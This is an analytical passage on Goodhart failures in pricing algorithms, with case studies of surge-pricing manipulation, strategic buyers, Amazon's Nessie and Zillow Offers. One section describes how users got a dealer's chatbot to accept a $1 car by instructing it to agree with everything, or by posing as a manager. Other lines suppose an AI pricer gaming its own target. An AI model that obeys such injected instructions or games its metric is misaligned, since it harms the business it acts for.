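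Most investigators arrive too late to run a trial, so they have to look for a price change unrelated to demand. The Uber fault on New Year's Eve was one, and Zillow's algorithm updates served the same purpose. A staggered launch is nearly as good if head office chose the order of the branches without considering their sales. If the records contain neither, the investigator can adjust for known influences, as Bertsimas and Kallus did for the car loans, and should record the verdict as less certain.

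### Gains that wear away

A shop raises its prices by 5% and immediately loses 2% of its sales. Revenue rises by 2.9%, since 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. But the higher prices also make some regular customers try other shops, and each month 1% more of them leave than would have otherwise.

| Month | Revenue compared with the old price | Cumulative gain, as a share of one month's old revenue |
|---|---|---|
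| 1 | +2.9% | +2.9% |
| 2 | +1.9% | +4.8% |
| 3 | +0.9% | +5.6% |
| 4 | −0.2% | +5.5% |
| 5 | −1.2% | +4.3% |
| 6 | −2.1% | +2.2% |
| 7 | −3.1% | −1.0% |

Monthly revenue is below its old level in the fourth month, and by the seventh the shop has lost everything it gained. By the twelfth month, revenue is almost 8% lower than it would have been.

The dates come later if the firm tracks profit instead of revenue. If supplying the goods costs 60% of the old price, the same rise increases monthly profit by about 10% at first. Monthly profit then stays above its old level until the eleventh month, and the cumulative gain lasts until the twenty-first.

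This price rise would pass a sound four-week randomised trial. Customers see the higher price at random, so confounding can't explain the result, and with enough customers, neither can luck. The 2.9% is a correct estimate of the price's effect on revenue in the first month. But the customers who will leave in May are still shopping in February, so February's figures can't reflect their departure.

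Repeating the trial doesn't reveal the damage. Suppose the shop tests a further 5% rise every quarter against the previous quarter's price, and each rise adds another 1% to the monthly loss of customers. All four trials show a gain of 2.9%, which compounds to about 12%, but revenue in the twelfth month is 14% below its starting level. Customers leaving because of last quarter's rise are in both groups of this quarter's trial, so the comparison cancels out their departures. To measure the loss, the shop would have to keep some customers on the original prices all year.

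### Measured losses and complaints

The rate of 1% a month is invented, and good measurements of the real effect are rare. The best known are by Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester, marketing researchers who ran field experiments with mail-order retailers. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (2010) followed more than 50,000 customers for 28 months and found that those who purchased an item and later saw the same firm selling it for less bought less from the firm afterwards. The effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. In earlier experiments, Anderson and Simester found that deep discounts increased later purchases by new customers but reduced them among established ones.

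This is direct evidence that a price can reduce a firm's later sales. It concerns price cuts, though, and the people who were annoyed had paid the earlier, higher price. It is therefore most relevant to programs that change prices often, since these will regularly show customers a lower price than they have just paid. It doesn't show how many people will leave after a 5% rise.

Uber's fares show a slower adjustment that doesn't depend on anyone being angry. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) examined what happened when Uber changed its standard fares in American cities. After an increase, drivers earned more per hour at first. They then spent less of their time carrying passengers, and after about two months their hourly earnings were close to the old level. A two-week trial of higher fares would have recorded the rise in drivers' pay but not the later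 fall. If Uber's goal had been to raise drivers' pay, a program that optimised early earnings would have kept raising fares with little lasting effect on pay.

Most of the other evidence consists of complaints and managers' fears. According to the Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026), American shoppers are angry and confused about the new pricing methods. The warnings of reputational damage in Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers* come from the study by Spann and colleagues and are based on managers' and experts' opinions. The Nordic restaurant chain kept its highest delivery fee close to the old flat fee because it feared a backlash. None of this evidence includes a count of lost customers. People often complain about a price but keep paying it, while others leave without complaining,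 so complaints are a poor measure of how many customers are lost.

Instacart's price tests should be grouped with the complaints. The company ended them in December 2025, which is evidence that it thought they did more harm than good. Instacart has published no figure for lost orders, and the tests themselves probably couldn't have produced one. Shoppers who had paid the lowest price could be just as angry at the news as those who had paid the highest, and if both groups lose trust equally, the difference between them stays the same. Only a comparison with people who hadn't heard about the tests, or with another platform, could reveal the loss.

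An investigator should record lost trust as a measured harm only if some group of customers demonstrably bought less than a comparable group. Otherwise, the record should say that people complained and that the effect on sales is unknown. A firm whose goal explicitly includes customers' trust can still count the complaints as harm, but it shouldn't count them as lost revenue without evidence.

### Causal Goodhart or too short a metric

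One can object that slow erosion isn't causal Goodhart. The shop wanted lasting profit but measured one month's revenue. It correctly estimated how the price would affect that month's revenue, and it would have rejected the rise if it had used a twelve-month metric. On this view, the shop's only mistake was to measure revenue over too short a period. Manheim and Garrabrant give the objection some support, because their conclusion lists errors from "myopic consideration of goals" separately from mistakes that come from ignoring causality. The objection also fits the rule that a gap which existed before anyone optimised isn't a Goodhart effect, because the metric already excluded later months when the shop began optimising.

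But a short-term metric can still be a good one. Before the program arrived, revenue was mostly high in months when many satisfied customers came to the shop, and satisfied customers come back. A month's revenue was therefore a fair guide to the following year's. The price rise increased revenue without making customers more satisfied, and in fact made them less so. After that, high revenue in March was a poor guide to revenue the next winter. This makes the failure causal under the wider 2018 definition.

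The distinction between selection and intervention helps classify individual cases. Suppose the owner had several branches and used a month's revenue only to choose which ones to keep. If the branches with the highest revenue in March generally turned out to be the most profitable over the following years, a month of revenue was enough for selection, and the failure is causal because the metric failed when the program acted on prices. If March revenue had never predicted later profit, perhaps because the shop sells Easter eggs, the metric was bad from the start and the program had no link to break.

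By this standard, most cases of erosion are causal, because in most businesses a good month is a sign of health until somebody starts acting specifically to produce one. The short horizon explains why nobody noticed in time. It also explains why the random-price test needs careful interpretation here. If the program's prices stayed up for a year, a favourable result from a four-week trial rules out confounding but not erosion.

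## Testing for manipulation by drivers, buyers and rivals

In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate the pricing program because they know how it will respond. Customers who gradually leave a shop after a price rise are only reacting to its prices. To test for manipulation, an investigator asks whether the failure would still have happened if the suspected manipulators couldn't observe the program's rule, and whether it would still have happened if they couldn't influence the program.

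An adversarial failure should disappear in both cases, but the airline's spiral-down effect disappears in only one. It would have stopped if the forecasts had ignored passengers' purchases, so the passengers did influence the program. But they bought cheap tickets to save money, and would have done so without knowing that the airline made forecasts, so the spiral is causal.

### Known metrics and new incentives

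Manheim and Garrabrant use the term adversarial misalignment for cases where another party already has its own aims and knows which metric the firm uses. They link it to the social scientist Donald Campbell's law that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it. Suppose the heater shop's program has learned that revenue is highest when it matches the lowest heater price in town. A rival advertises a single heater at £15, waits for the shop to match that price, buys the shop's stock at £5 below cost and resells it for £30, though the shop never offered the rival any reward for doing this.

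In a cobra effect, the firm offers a reward. In the normal form, the other party can change a cause of the metric, one that the firm overlooked or treated as fixed. In surge pricing, the reward is the higher fare, and the cause is the number of drivers with the app open, which drivers can reduce by closing it.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the rewarded party only selects among existing options. For example, a branch manager on commission might promote goods that sell well but that customers often return. An AI pricer that games its own target could produce either form.

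Drivers, buyers and rivals can manipulate a pricing algorithm through any of the mechanisms in the earlier tests, so a positive result on one of those tests doesn't rule out manipulation.

### The log-offs at Reagan National Airport

In May 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that 120 to 150 drivers would gather in the airport's waiting lot for the busy evening hours. Several times a night, they created a surge by all closing their apps for a minute or two, until the fare had risen far enough.

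Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes a driver who said the drivers knew when planes landed and went offline five minutes before. The surge then added $10, $12 or sometimes $19 to a fare, and they went back online to collect it.

Suppose 120 drivers are waiting on a ride-hailing platform and 100 people request a ride at the normal fare. Everyone gets a car, and the passengers pay a total of 100 normal fares. If 80 drivers log off, the program counts 40 cars for 100 requests and raises the multiplier to 2.5, as it would on an ordinary busy evening, and the drivers then log back on.

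| | Everyone stays logged on | 80 drivers log off, then return |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rides | 100 | 70 |
| Cars left idle | 20 | 50 |
| Total paid, in normal fares | 100 | 175 |
| Requests at that fare that end in a trip | 100% | 100% |

Thirty people go without a ride while fifty cars stand idle, yet the completion rate is perfect in both columns. If the platform takes a fixed share of each fare, its revenue also rises. An investigator who looked only at completion rate and revenue would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. But the platform is harmed because it loses trips and its passengers are annoyed by a shortage that didn't exist.

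If only twenty drivers log off, 100 cars are still visible and there is no shortage, so more have to take part. Each of them would also be tempted to stay logged on and take a passenger at once. These difficulties may explain why the practice came to light at an airport, where drivers wait together for hours.

Lior Zalmanson, a professor at the University of Haifa who has studied Uber drivers with Mareike Möhlmann, told Youn that his team found some similar incidents outside airports in 2016 and 2017. Drivers tried to coordinate online and created surges by staying away from certain areas. Zalmanson connected this to the way the platforms manage drivers. In his account, drivers feel isolated, see the company's commission rise, and can't understand an algorithm that seems to hurt their pay, so some try to regain a sense of control by gaming it.

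It is unclear how common the log-offs were. The surge amounts come from an anonymous driver. Uber said that the behaviour was neither widespread nor permitted, and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft said that drivers could lose their accounts for manipulation. Neither company gave figures. Zalmanson thought that only Uber could detect such patterns with near certainty.

Uber could test for manipulation by rerunning its pricing program on the same evening's data, but with the number of drivers who were logged on just before the mass log-off. If the surge disappears, the log-off caused it. The same test would change little for the Sydney rail outage, because the trains had really stopped. By their own account, the drivers timed their log-offs to the landings and waited for the surge before returning, so they knew the rule.

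### Buyers who refuse good prices

By turning down a price worth paying, a buyer can mislead a program that learns from sales. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study this problem for online advertising in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. Website owners sell advertising space through automatic auctions, but a substantial share of these have only one bidder, so the price depends on the minimum that the seller's program sets. The same advertiser may buy thousands of spaces a day.

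Suppose a builder needs one heater from the shop in each of two weeks and values each at £60. The shop's program starts at £50. If the builder refuses, the program treats £50 as too high and cuts the price by 40%, to £30.

- If the builder accepts both times, the shop receives £100 and the builder gains £10 a week, or £20 in total.
- If the builder refuses in the first week and accepts in the second, the shop receives £30 and the builder gains £60 − £30 = £30.

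The builder does better by refusing, even though it means a week without a heater. Amin and colleagues call the seller's loss strategic regret, and measure it against the best fixed price offered to a truthful buyer, meaning one who accepts any price up to the true value. Here that price is £60, which would have brought in £120, so the strategic regret is £90.

The shop's records would not show this loss. If the builder refuses every price above £30, the sales data correctly show that £30 sells and £50 doesn't. Many learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to do almost as well as the best fixed price in hindsight. Amin and colleagues point out that this guarantee still holds against a buyer who accepts only very low prices, but is of little use, because a very low price was the best one in hindsight.

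The result depends on the builder's patience. If a pound next week is worth γ pounds this week, accepting twice is worth 10 + 10γ and refusing first is worth 30γ. Refusing first is the better choice only when γ is above one half. A builder with a freezing site to heat would probably take the £50 price.

Smaller price cuts also help the shop, but a longer relationship hurts it. With a cut of 10% after each refusal, refusing in the two-week case would gain the builder only £15, so accepting is better. Over ten weeks, a fully patient builder does best by refusing three times.

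| Weeks refused at the start | Price afterwards | Builder's total gain | Shop's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50.00 | £100 | £500 |
| 1 | £45.00 | £135 | £405 |
| 2 | £40.50 | £156 | £324 |
| 3 | £36.45 | £165 | £255 |
| 4 | £32.81 | £163 | £197 |

Amin and colleagues analyse this rule, which they call Monotone, for a buyer whose value for the good never changes. They prove that such a buyer keeps accepting after the first acceptance. For T rounds, they suggest multiplying the price by √T / (1 + √T) after each refusal, a cut of about 9% for 100 rounds and 1% for 10,000. With cuts of this size, the share of revenue lost shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds increases, provided the buyer is impatient enough.

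One proposed rule for a buyer whose value varies from round to round separates learning from selling. The program tries each price for a set number of rounds, then charges the best one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie during the selling rounds, because those answers don't affect any later price. Lying during the learning rounds can still benefit the buyer, but the longer the learning lasts, the more good purchases the buyer must give up to do it.

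No rule protects a seller completely from a patient buyer. Amin and colleagues measure patience by adding up the weights the buyer gives to all the rounds. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, the total stays below ten, however many rounds there are. If every round counts equally, the total is the number of rounds. They prove that in the worst case the seller's loss grows at least in proportion to this total. A seller facing a fully patient buyer may therefore lose a fixed share of the possible revenue, no matter how long its program learns.

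These are theoretical results, and they assume that the seller announces its rule in advance. A seller that keeps the rule secret or randomises its prices would be harder to exploit. The problem also requires repeat buyers. If every customer buys one heater and never returns, a refusal benefits only the next customer, so nobody gains by lying. An investigator should therefore look first at large repeat customers, especially any who often refuse a price and later buy the same thing for less. That pattern isn't proof, because a customer's budget may have been tight in the first week. It is better evidence if the customer was paying another supplier more than the refused price at the time.

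### The $1 Chevrolet Tahoe

In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot on its website. A customer, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything he said and then offered $1 for a 2024 Tahoe. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* records the reply: "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies." The headline of Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot* (2023) gives the car's price as $76,000.

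There is no sign that Bakke got the car. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that the offer was not legally binding and that Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive said that most people who tried couldn't get the chatbot to go off script. The Autopian tested the chatbots about a day after the story spread and found them largely locked down, so it couldn't confirm that the published screenshots were genuine.

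A smaller discount would have been more dangerous than the $1 sale, which any employee would stop. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) describes how the data scientist Colin Fraser convinced the same chatbot that he was a manager at the dealership and talked the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, with a restaurant dinner and a weekend at a luxury resort included. A 7% discount looks like ordinary haggling and could go through unnoticed if the chatbot had the power to close deals.

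The case passes both parts of the test for manipulation. Bakke knew that the chatbot followed instructions, and the $1 price would not have appeared if he had been unable to instruct it. But it probably isn't a Goodhart effect, because nothing suggests that the chatbot was optimizing a number such as revenue or deals closed. It agreed to the price because it had been instructed to agree. Arguably, its developers had trained it to give answers that people rate highly, and Bakke exploited the resulting tendency to agree. But the dealer wasn't running that training, and its problem was that strangers could give its chatbot instructions.

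The classification would change if the dealer had let the chatbot set its own discounts and scored it on the number of deals agreed. Customers who learned this could insist on absurd terms, and the chatbot would accept those terms because each deal would raise its score.

### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states filed an antitrust suit against Amazon in September 2023. One of the FTC's claims concerns an algorithm that Amazon called Project Nessie. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other online stores' programs copied its prices, and found that in many cases they raised their prices when Amazon did.

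Amazon normally copied other stores' price changes to the penny and never moved first. The exception was its Nessie algorithm, which predicted how likely the cheapest rival for each product was to follow a price rise. Amazon raised prices where that was most likely and kept the higher price if the rival followed. The FTC says Amazon considered the risk worthwhile if other stores followed at least 20% of the time.

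A success rate of one in five can be enough because a failed attempt is brief. Suppose Amazon sells 100 toasters a day at a profit of $4 each and raises the price by $1. The rival takes a day to respond, during which Amazon sells 70 toasters and its profit falls from $400 to $350. If the rival doesn't follow, Amazon lowers its price again. If it does, Amazon sells 98 toasters a day at a profit of $5 each, or $490. Five attempts cost $250, and the one that succeeds brings in an extra $90 a day, which recovers the cost within three days.

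The FTC alleges that Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 to 2018, by Amazon's calculations. In April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items whose prices Nessie had set. Amazon switched Nessie off during the Christmas shopping season and its Prime Day sale, when the media were paying more attention, and paused it in 2019. In January 2022, a senior executive asked about turning "our old friend Nessie" back on.

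Amazon's spokesman told Fortune (2023) that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised Nessie, an old tool meant to stop the company's price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said Amazon ran it for a few years on some products, but it didn't work as intended and the company scrapped it.

Former employees' accounts make part of this plausible. GeekWire reported their description of how Amazon and other stores matched a sale price at the retailer Target, then stayed at that price after the sale ended because they were still matching one another. One store had to raise its price first to end this, and a tool that predicted which others would follow would be useful for that. But the FTC says that Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit, which is hard to reconcile with a tool for correcting unsustainable prices. A trial could settle which products Nessie covered.

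In September 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the Nessie claim. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) notes Amazon's objections that the claim came too late and conflicted with settled precedent. The judge had to assume at that stage that the FTC's factual allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that they are. In March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over what Law360 called Amazon's "price hike project".

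The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025), and the judge has since refused to delay it further (Koenig, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, 2026). On 16 October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to remove the Nessie claims from the case (Riley, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*, 2026). In late November both sides were still opposing each other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*, 2026).

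If the allegations are true, Amazon noticed that its rivals' programs matched its prices and exploited this by changing its own prices to influence theirs. Whether this is a Goodhart effect depends on how the rivals chose their rule. A program that simply copies Amazon's price has no metric, and neither did the two programs that priced the fly book. But a store that had tested several rules and kept price matching because it earned the most money would have been optimising, and Amazon's price would then have stopped being a reliable guide to the market.

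Even then, the rival may not have lost anything. Suppose it sells 50 toasters a day at a profit of $4 each, and would sell 49 at a profit of $5 each if it raised its price after Amazon did. Its daily profit would rise from $200 to $245. It could earn more by keeping its price low and taking Amazon's customers, but only until Amazon lowered its price again. The shoppers pay for the increase, as in Brown and MacKay's model of coercion, and they aren't the principal of either program. Nessie is therefore a doubtful case of adversarial Goodhart, even though the allegation of manipulation is well documented.

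### Manipulation and ordinary self-interest

People often respond to prices without manipulating anything. A useful test for manipulation is whether they would have acted the same way if the program had ignored their actions. A driver who goes home because fares are low would still go home. A driver who closes the app in a full waiting lot, five minutes before a plane lands, would have no reason to do so if it didn't affect the fare.

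Drivers' strikes show why the investigator needs to find out why drivers went offline. On 8 May 2019, shortly before the airport story, Uber and Lyft drivers around the world switched off their apps for part or all of the day to protest about pay and conditions. This may well have raised fares in some places. But the strikers were trying to put pressure on the companies, and most would presumably have taken part even without surge pricing. A surge caused by the strike would therefore be an extremal case.

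The customers of the Nordic restaurant chain who waited for a lower delivery fee were also acting out of self-interest. They had noticed that the fee changed, and they would have waited for the next dip whether or not the algorithm counted their orders. The builder who turns down a £50 heater worth £60 to them is different, because the refusal costs £10 and pays off only if the program learns from it.

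When nobody has admitted to manipulation, the best evidence of it is therefore an action that makes sense only as a way of influencing the program. Coordination strengthens the case but isn't necessary, since the builder acts alone. The classification also doesn't depend on whether the behaviour was wrong, because the surge has the same cause either way. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, told Youn that drivers were finding ways to cover their basic needs within the platforms' terms, while Lyft treated such allegations as possible fraud.

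Some people exploit an algorithm's mistakes without trying to change what it does. Home sellers who know about a damp basement, for example, can accept the algorithm's offer when it is too high and refuse it when it is too low. They don't affect the offers, but they decide which ones become purchases.

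## Classifying a failure with several causes: Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, a business run by the property website Zillow, bought homes from people who wanted a quick sale, then renovated and resold them. Zillow closed the business in November 2021 after paying too much for thousands of homes. Each of the four tests points to a cause in this case, so an investigator has to decide which cause mattered most.

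### From launch to closure

Zillow launched Zillow Offers in April 2018 as an iBuyer, or instant buyer, which uses automated valuations to make quick cash offers for homes. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by shareholders who sued Zillow, describes how it set prices. A homeowner asked for an offer, usually after looking up the home's Zestimate. Pricing staff adjusted that figure, and models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then offered the price at which it expected to resell the home, minus the cost of repairs.

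The company meant to earn its money from fees and aimed for a return before interest of between −2% and +2% on each home. Such thin margins would be profitable only at a large scale, so in 2019 the chief executive, Rich Barton, set targets of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion in revenue within five years.

Then house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had predicted. The return per home reached 6.7% in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5% in the first quarter of 2021, far above the limit. But Zillow's offers had been too low to attract enough owners. It bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, fewer than planned, and one senior vice-president reportedly called this a "code red".

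The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) summarises the shareholders' allegation that Zillow responded with a programme called Project Ketchup. They allege that purchasing managers added up to 7% to the price the algorithm had set, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. They also allege that Zillow ordered fewer repairs and paid contractors less, so many contractors took on less work and homes that Zillow couldn't yet sell piled up.

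In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would buy no more homes that year, which Zillow blamed on a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later the company was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. On 2 November it announced that it was closing Zillow Offers and cutting a quarter of its staff.

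Press reports of the third-quarter loss differ because they use different measures. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its Homes segment lost $381 million before interest, depreciation and share-based pay, and $422 million before tax. The Real Deal (2022) reports a home-flipping loss of about $880 million for the whole year, and an average loss of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

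Zillow Group (2021) told investors on a call that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer had gone on to sell to it. The company also said that the necessary scale would require too much equity capital, a reason for closing that had little to do with valuation (quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*). An investigator should therefore classify the loss on the homes bought in 2021, not the broader decision to close the business.

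### What Zillow was optimising

Like the published Zestimate, the valuation model was only meant to be accurate. Zillow tried to raise the number of homes it bought. Staff compared that number with the annual plan on a dashboard they updated daily, and a former data scientist told the shareholders' lawyers that missed purchase targets were a frequent topic at monthly meetings.

Purchases were a reasonable stand-in for lasting profit. A firm that values homes well can make offers that owners accept without overpaying, so good valuations lead to more purchases. Barton also expected growth to reduce the cost of handling each home. If managers raised offers by hand, that still counts as optimisation, because they did it to increase the metric, but blaming "the algorithm" for the loss would then be too simple.

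### Errors that average out

Every valuation contains some error, so the regressional test is positive in a weak sense. But independent errors mostly cancel out across many homes. If each valuation has a standard error of 5% and Zillow buys 9,680 homes regardless of the errors, its average error is likely to be around 0.05%. On a $400,000 home that is $200, far less than $25,000.

The errors stop cancelling out when owners choose among offers. If an owner gets unbiased offers from three equally accurate iBuyers and takes the highest, it will on average be 4.2% more than the home is worth, even if the owner knows nothing about the home's value. This is the winner's curse in its original sense. But Zillow had apparently been offering too little in early 2021, and iBuyers were already competing for the same homes before that summer. Selection among rival offers may have added to the loss, but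 it doesn't explain why a profit turned into a loss within months.

### Owners who know more than the buyer

Owners often do know something about a home's value that the buyer doesn't. Suppose a company values homes correctly on average, with a standard error of 5%, and offers exactly its valuation. Owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that. Half of them refuse because the valuation is too low. For those who accept, the average overpayment is

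5% × √(2/π) ≈ 4.0%

Although its valuations are unbiased, the company overpays on average for the homes it buys, by $16,000 on a $400,000 home. This is adverse selection, which means trading mostly with better-informed people who benefit from one's pricing errors.

A company can reduce the problem by serving owners who will give up some money for a fast sale. The table shows what happens in the example if owners accept offers as low as 5% below the true value, and what happens if managers add 7% to every offer.

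| Lowest offer owners accept | Added to every offer | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% below true value | Nothing | 84% | 1.4% |
| True value | Nothing | 50% | 4.0% |
| True value | 7% | 92% | 7.8% |

Adding 7% raises the average overpayment by less than four percentage points, because owners of better homes also start to accept. Adverse selection becomes a smaller part of the problem, but the company now overpays nearly every seller.

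*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found signs of adverse selection throughout the industry. iBuyers avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to value from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns on homes that were difficult to price. An algorithm has trouble capturing the view from a window or the state of the neighbour's house, but the owner knows both. Even so, iBuyers paid on average 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, and resold them for about 5% more than they had paid. Many of their sellers were in a hurry, so adverse selection limited the business but did not make its trading unprofitable.

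Zillow cited a check on the accuracy of its offers that covered only homes it didn't buy. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, their homes fetched within 1% of its offer. Zillow's offers on the homes it bought could still have been much too high. Suppose it makes unbiased offers on 100 similar homes and ten owners accept, as in the 10% figure above. If the other ninety homes sell for 1% more than the offers, Zillow must have overvalued the ten it bought by an average of 9% for the errors to balance. The true figure may have been far lower, but the check couldn't have ruled out 9%.

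Owners do not meet the test for manipulation, because they would refuse a low offer even if Zillow learned nothing from the refusal. But they exploit Zillow's rule of buying at the estimated value, and their gain equals Zillow's error. Adverse selection therefore belongs in the adversarial class, although an investigator should record that nobody manipulated anything.

Owners' better knowledge of problems such as leaking roofs can't be the main explanation for the loss, because owners already had that advantage in 2018. Something must have made it cost Zillow more money in 2021.

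### A market unlike the records

The housing market had changed, and forecasters struggled. *J. Tucker Testimony* (Tucker, 2021), prepared for a congressional committee, reports that annual growth in American home values rose from under 4% in February 2020 to over 13% in May 2021, and that homes typically sold after seven days on the market. *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (Carlson, 2021) cites a record rise of nearly 20% in a national index in the year to August. Fortune (2021) recalls that Zillow had predicted falling prices at the start of the pandemic, and Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes an outside economist as saying that "COVID broke our models".

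Home prices were still rising when Zillow lost its money. A company that pays the price it expects a home to reach can lose money in a rising market if prices rise more slowly than it forecast. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and Zillow expects to sell it in four months. If it forecasts growth of 1.5% a month, it expects a resale price of about $424,500 and offers that amount. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the home sells for about $408,100, and Zillow loses $16,400 even though the home gained $8,100 in value.

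A model that learns from recent sales forecasts too little growth while the market is accelerating and too much once it slows. These errors would fit the low offers of early 2021 and the high ones of that summer, even without any intervention by managers.

The fast market also undermined the reason for selling to an iBuyer. Buchak and colleagues report that in June 2021 the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Owners who can sell quickly anyway have little reason to accept less for speed. This change moves the company from the first row of the table above to the second, and its average overpayment rises from 1.4% to 4.0% although its valuations are as good as before. In Buchak and colleagues' model, an iBuyer should buy almost nothing in a market where homes typically sell in 30 days. About 80% of the homes it does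 buy as being in good condition are actually of low quality.

These are extremal effects. Zillow assumed that recent prices were a guide to the next few months and that homeowners would pay for speed, and both assumptions became unreliable. But Zillow Offers meets only part of the extremal test, because it is doubtful that the business had ever served Zillow well in ordinary conditions. The Homes segment also lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, although the pandemic interrupted business that year.

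Rival iBuyers faced the same market, but according to Buchak and colleagues, they appear to have reduced their purchases in late 2021, and the model suggests that they were right to. A change in the market therefore explains why buying homes became dangerous, but not why Zillow bought five times as many as it had in the first quarter. Buchak and colleagues don't speculate about why Zillow expanded more aggressively.

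### Buying more homes by paying more

Zillow could have altered the link between purchases and profit in two ways. First, its own buying could have pushed up local house prices and so corrupted the data behind its valuations, though this seems unlikely to have mattered much. All iBuyers together accounted for about 6% of home sales in Phoenix in 2018, according to Buchak and colleagues. In the home-value feedback study, errors in Zillow's published estimates also faded over successive rounds.

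The volume target is a better candidate. As long as offers followed valuations, Zillow could buy more homes mainly by valuing them better or by making the service more attractive. If managers raised all offers, purchases would rise without either improvement, and high volume would no longer indicate that the business was doing well. This is causal Goodhart under the 2018 definition.

The other half of the link also failed, because higher volume did not lower costs. Zillow was buying about three homes for each one it sold. Its results show that it missed its $1.45 billion revenue forecast for the segment by more than $250 million, mainly because it couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. Empty homes cost money to keep, and longer waits made each sale depend on a more distant price forecast. This evidence comes from Zillow itself, so it doesn't depend on the shareholders' claims about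 Project Ketchup.

The evidence for the 7% additions is weaker because it comes from a lawsuit that draws on former employees and press reports, and no court has ruled on whether it is true. Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* explains that the judge let most of the claims proceed partly because Zillow had praised its algorithm while allegedly setting prices by other means. On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. A judge still has to approve the settlement, according to Stempel's *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (2026). If that happens, no trial will establish how often managers raised offers or by how much.

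Some increase in offers was also sensible. Zillow had been earning 5.5% on each home when it wanted no more than 2%. On that spring's figures, even paying 7% more for every home would have meant a return of about −1.5%, which was within the limits. Managers could have believed they were correcting a pricing error. If so, their mistake was to treat a return that came largely from an unusual rise in house prices as money they could afford to give away.

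### Choosing the primary cause

The average loss of $25,000 is about 6% of a $400,000 home, a swing of nearly twelve percentage points from the 5.5% gain in early 2021. Adding 7% to every offer would explain at most about 60% of that swing, and less if managers often added a smaller amount. The market and adverse selection have to account for the rest.

The size of Zillow's write-down depended on how many homes it bought as well as the loss on each. The write-down comes to about $31,400 for each home Zillow bought in the third quarter. If it had bought 1,856 homes, as in the first quarter, and overpaid by the same amount on each, the write-down would have been about $58 million instead of $304 million.

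In a mixed case, the primary variety is the one addressed by the single change that would have prevented most of the loss. The change must leave the firm free to pursue its goal, because closing the business in 2020 would have prevented every later loss but explains none of them. It must also be a change that could have lasted. Any change that lowered offers, such as a discount for adverse selection or a more cautious price forecast, would have reduced the number of owners who accepted. As long as purchases remained the target, managers who were behind on them would have had a reason to raise offers again.

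Removing the volume target would also have removed the reason to raise offers, and this change meets both conditions. Zillow would still have lost money on some homes when the market changed, but it would have owned far fewer homes and probably paid less for each. Zillow Offers is therefore primarily a causal failure.

A contributing variety is one that made the loss substantially larger but would have done much less damage without the primary cause. Timing helps identify it, because a weakness that was also present in profitable quarters can't by itself explain the unprofitable ones. The changed market is therefore a better choice here than the owners' knowledge. The record should list extremal as the contributing variety and note that adverse selection was one way the market change caused harm.

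Zillow could check this verdict against its own records. For each home it presumably has the algorithm's value, the price it paid and the eventual sale price, and it can look up what the homes it failed to buy sold for. Measured as a percentage of the sale price, the average overpayment is then the sum of three parts:

overpayment = managers' additions + average error on all homes valued + extra error on homes bought

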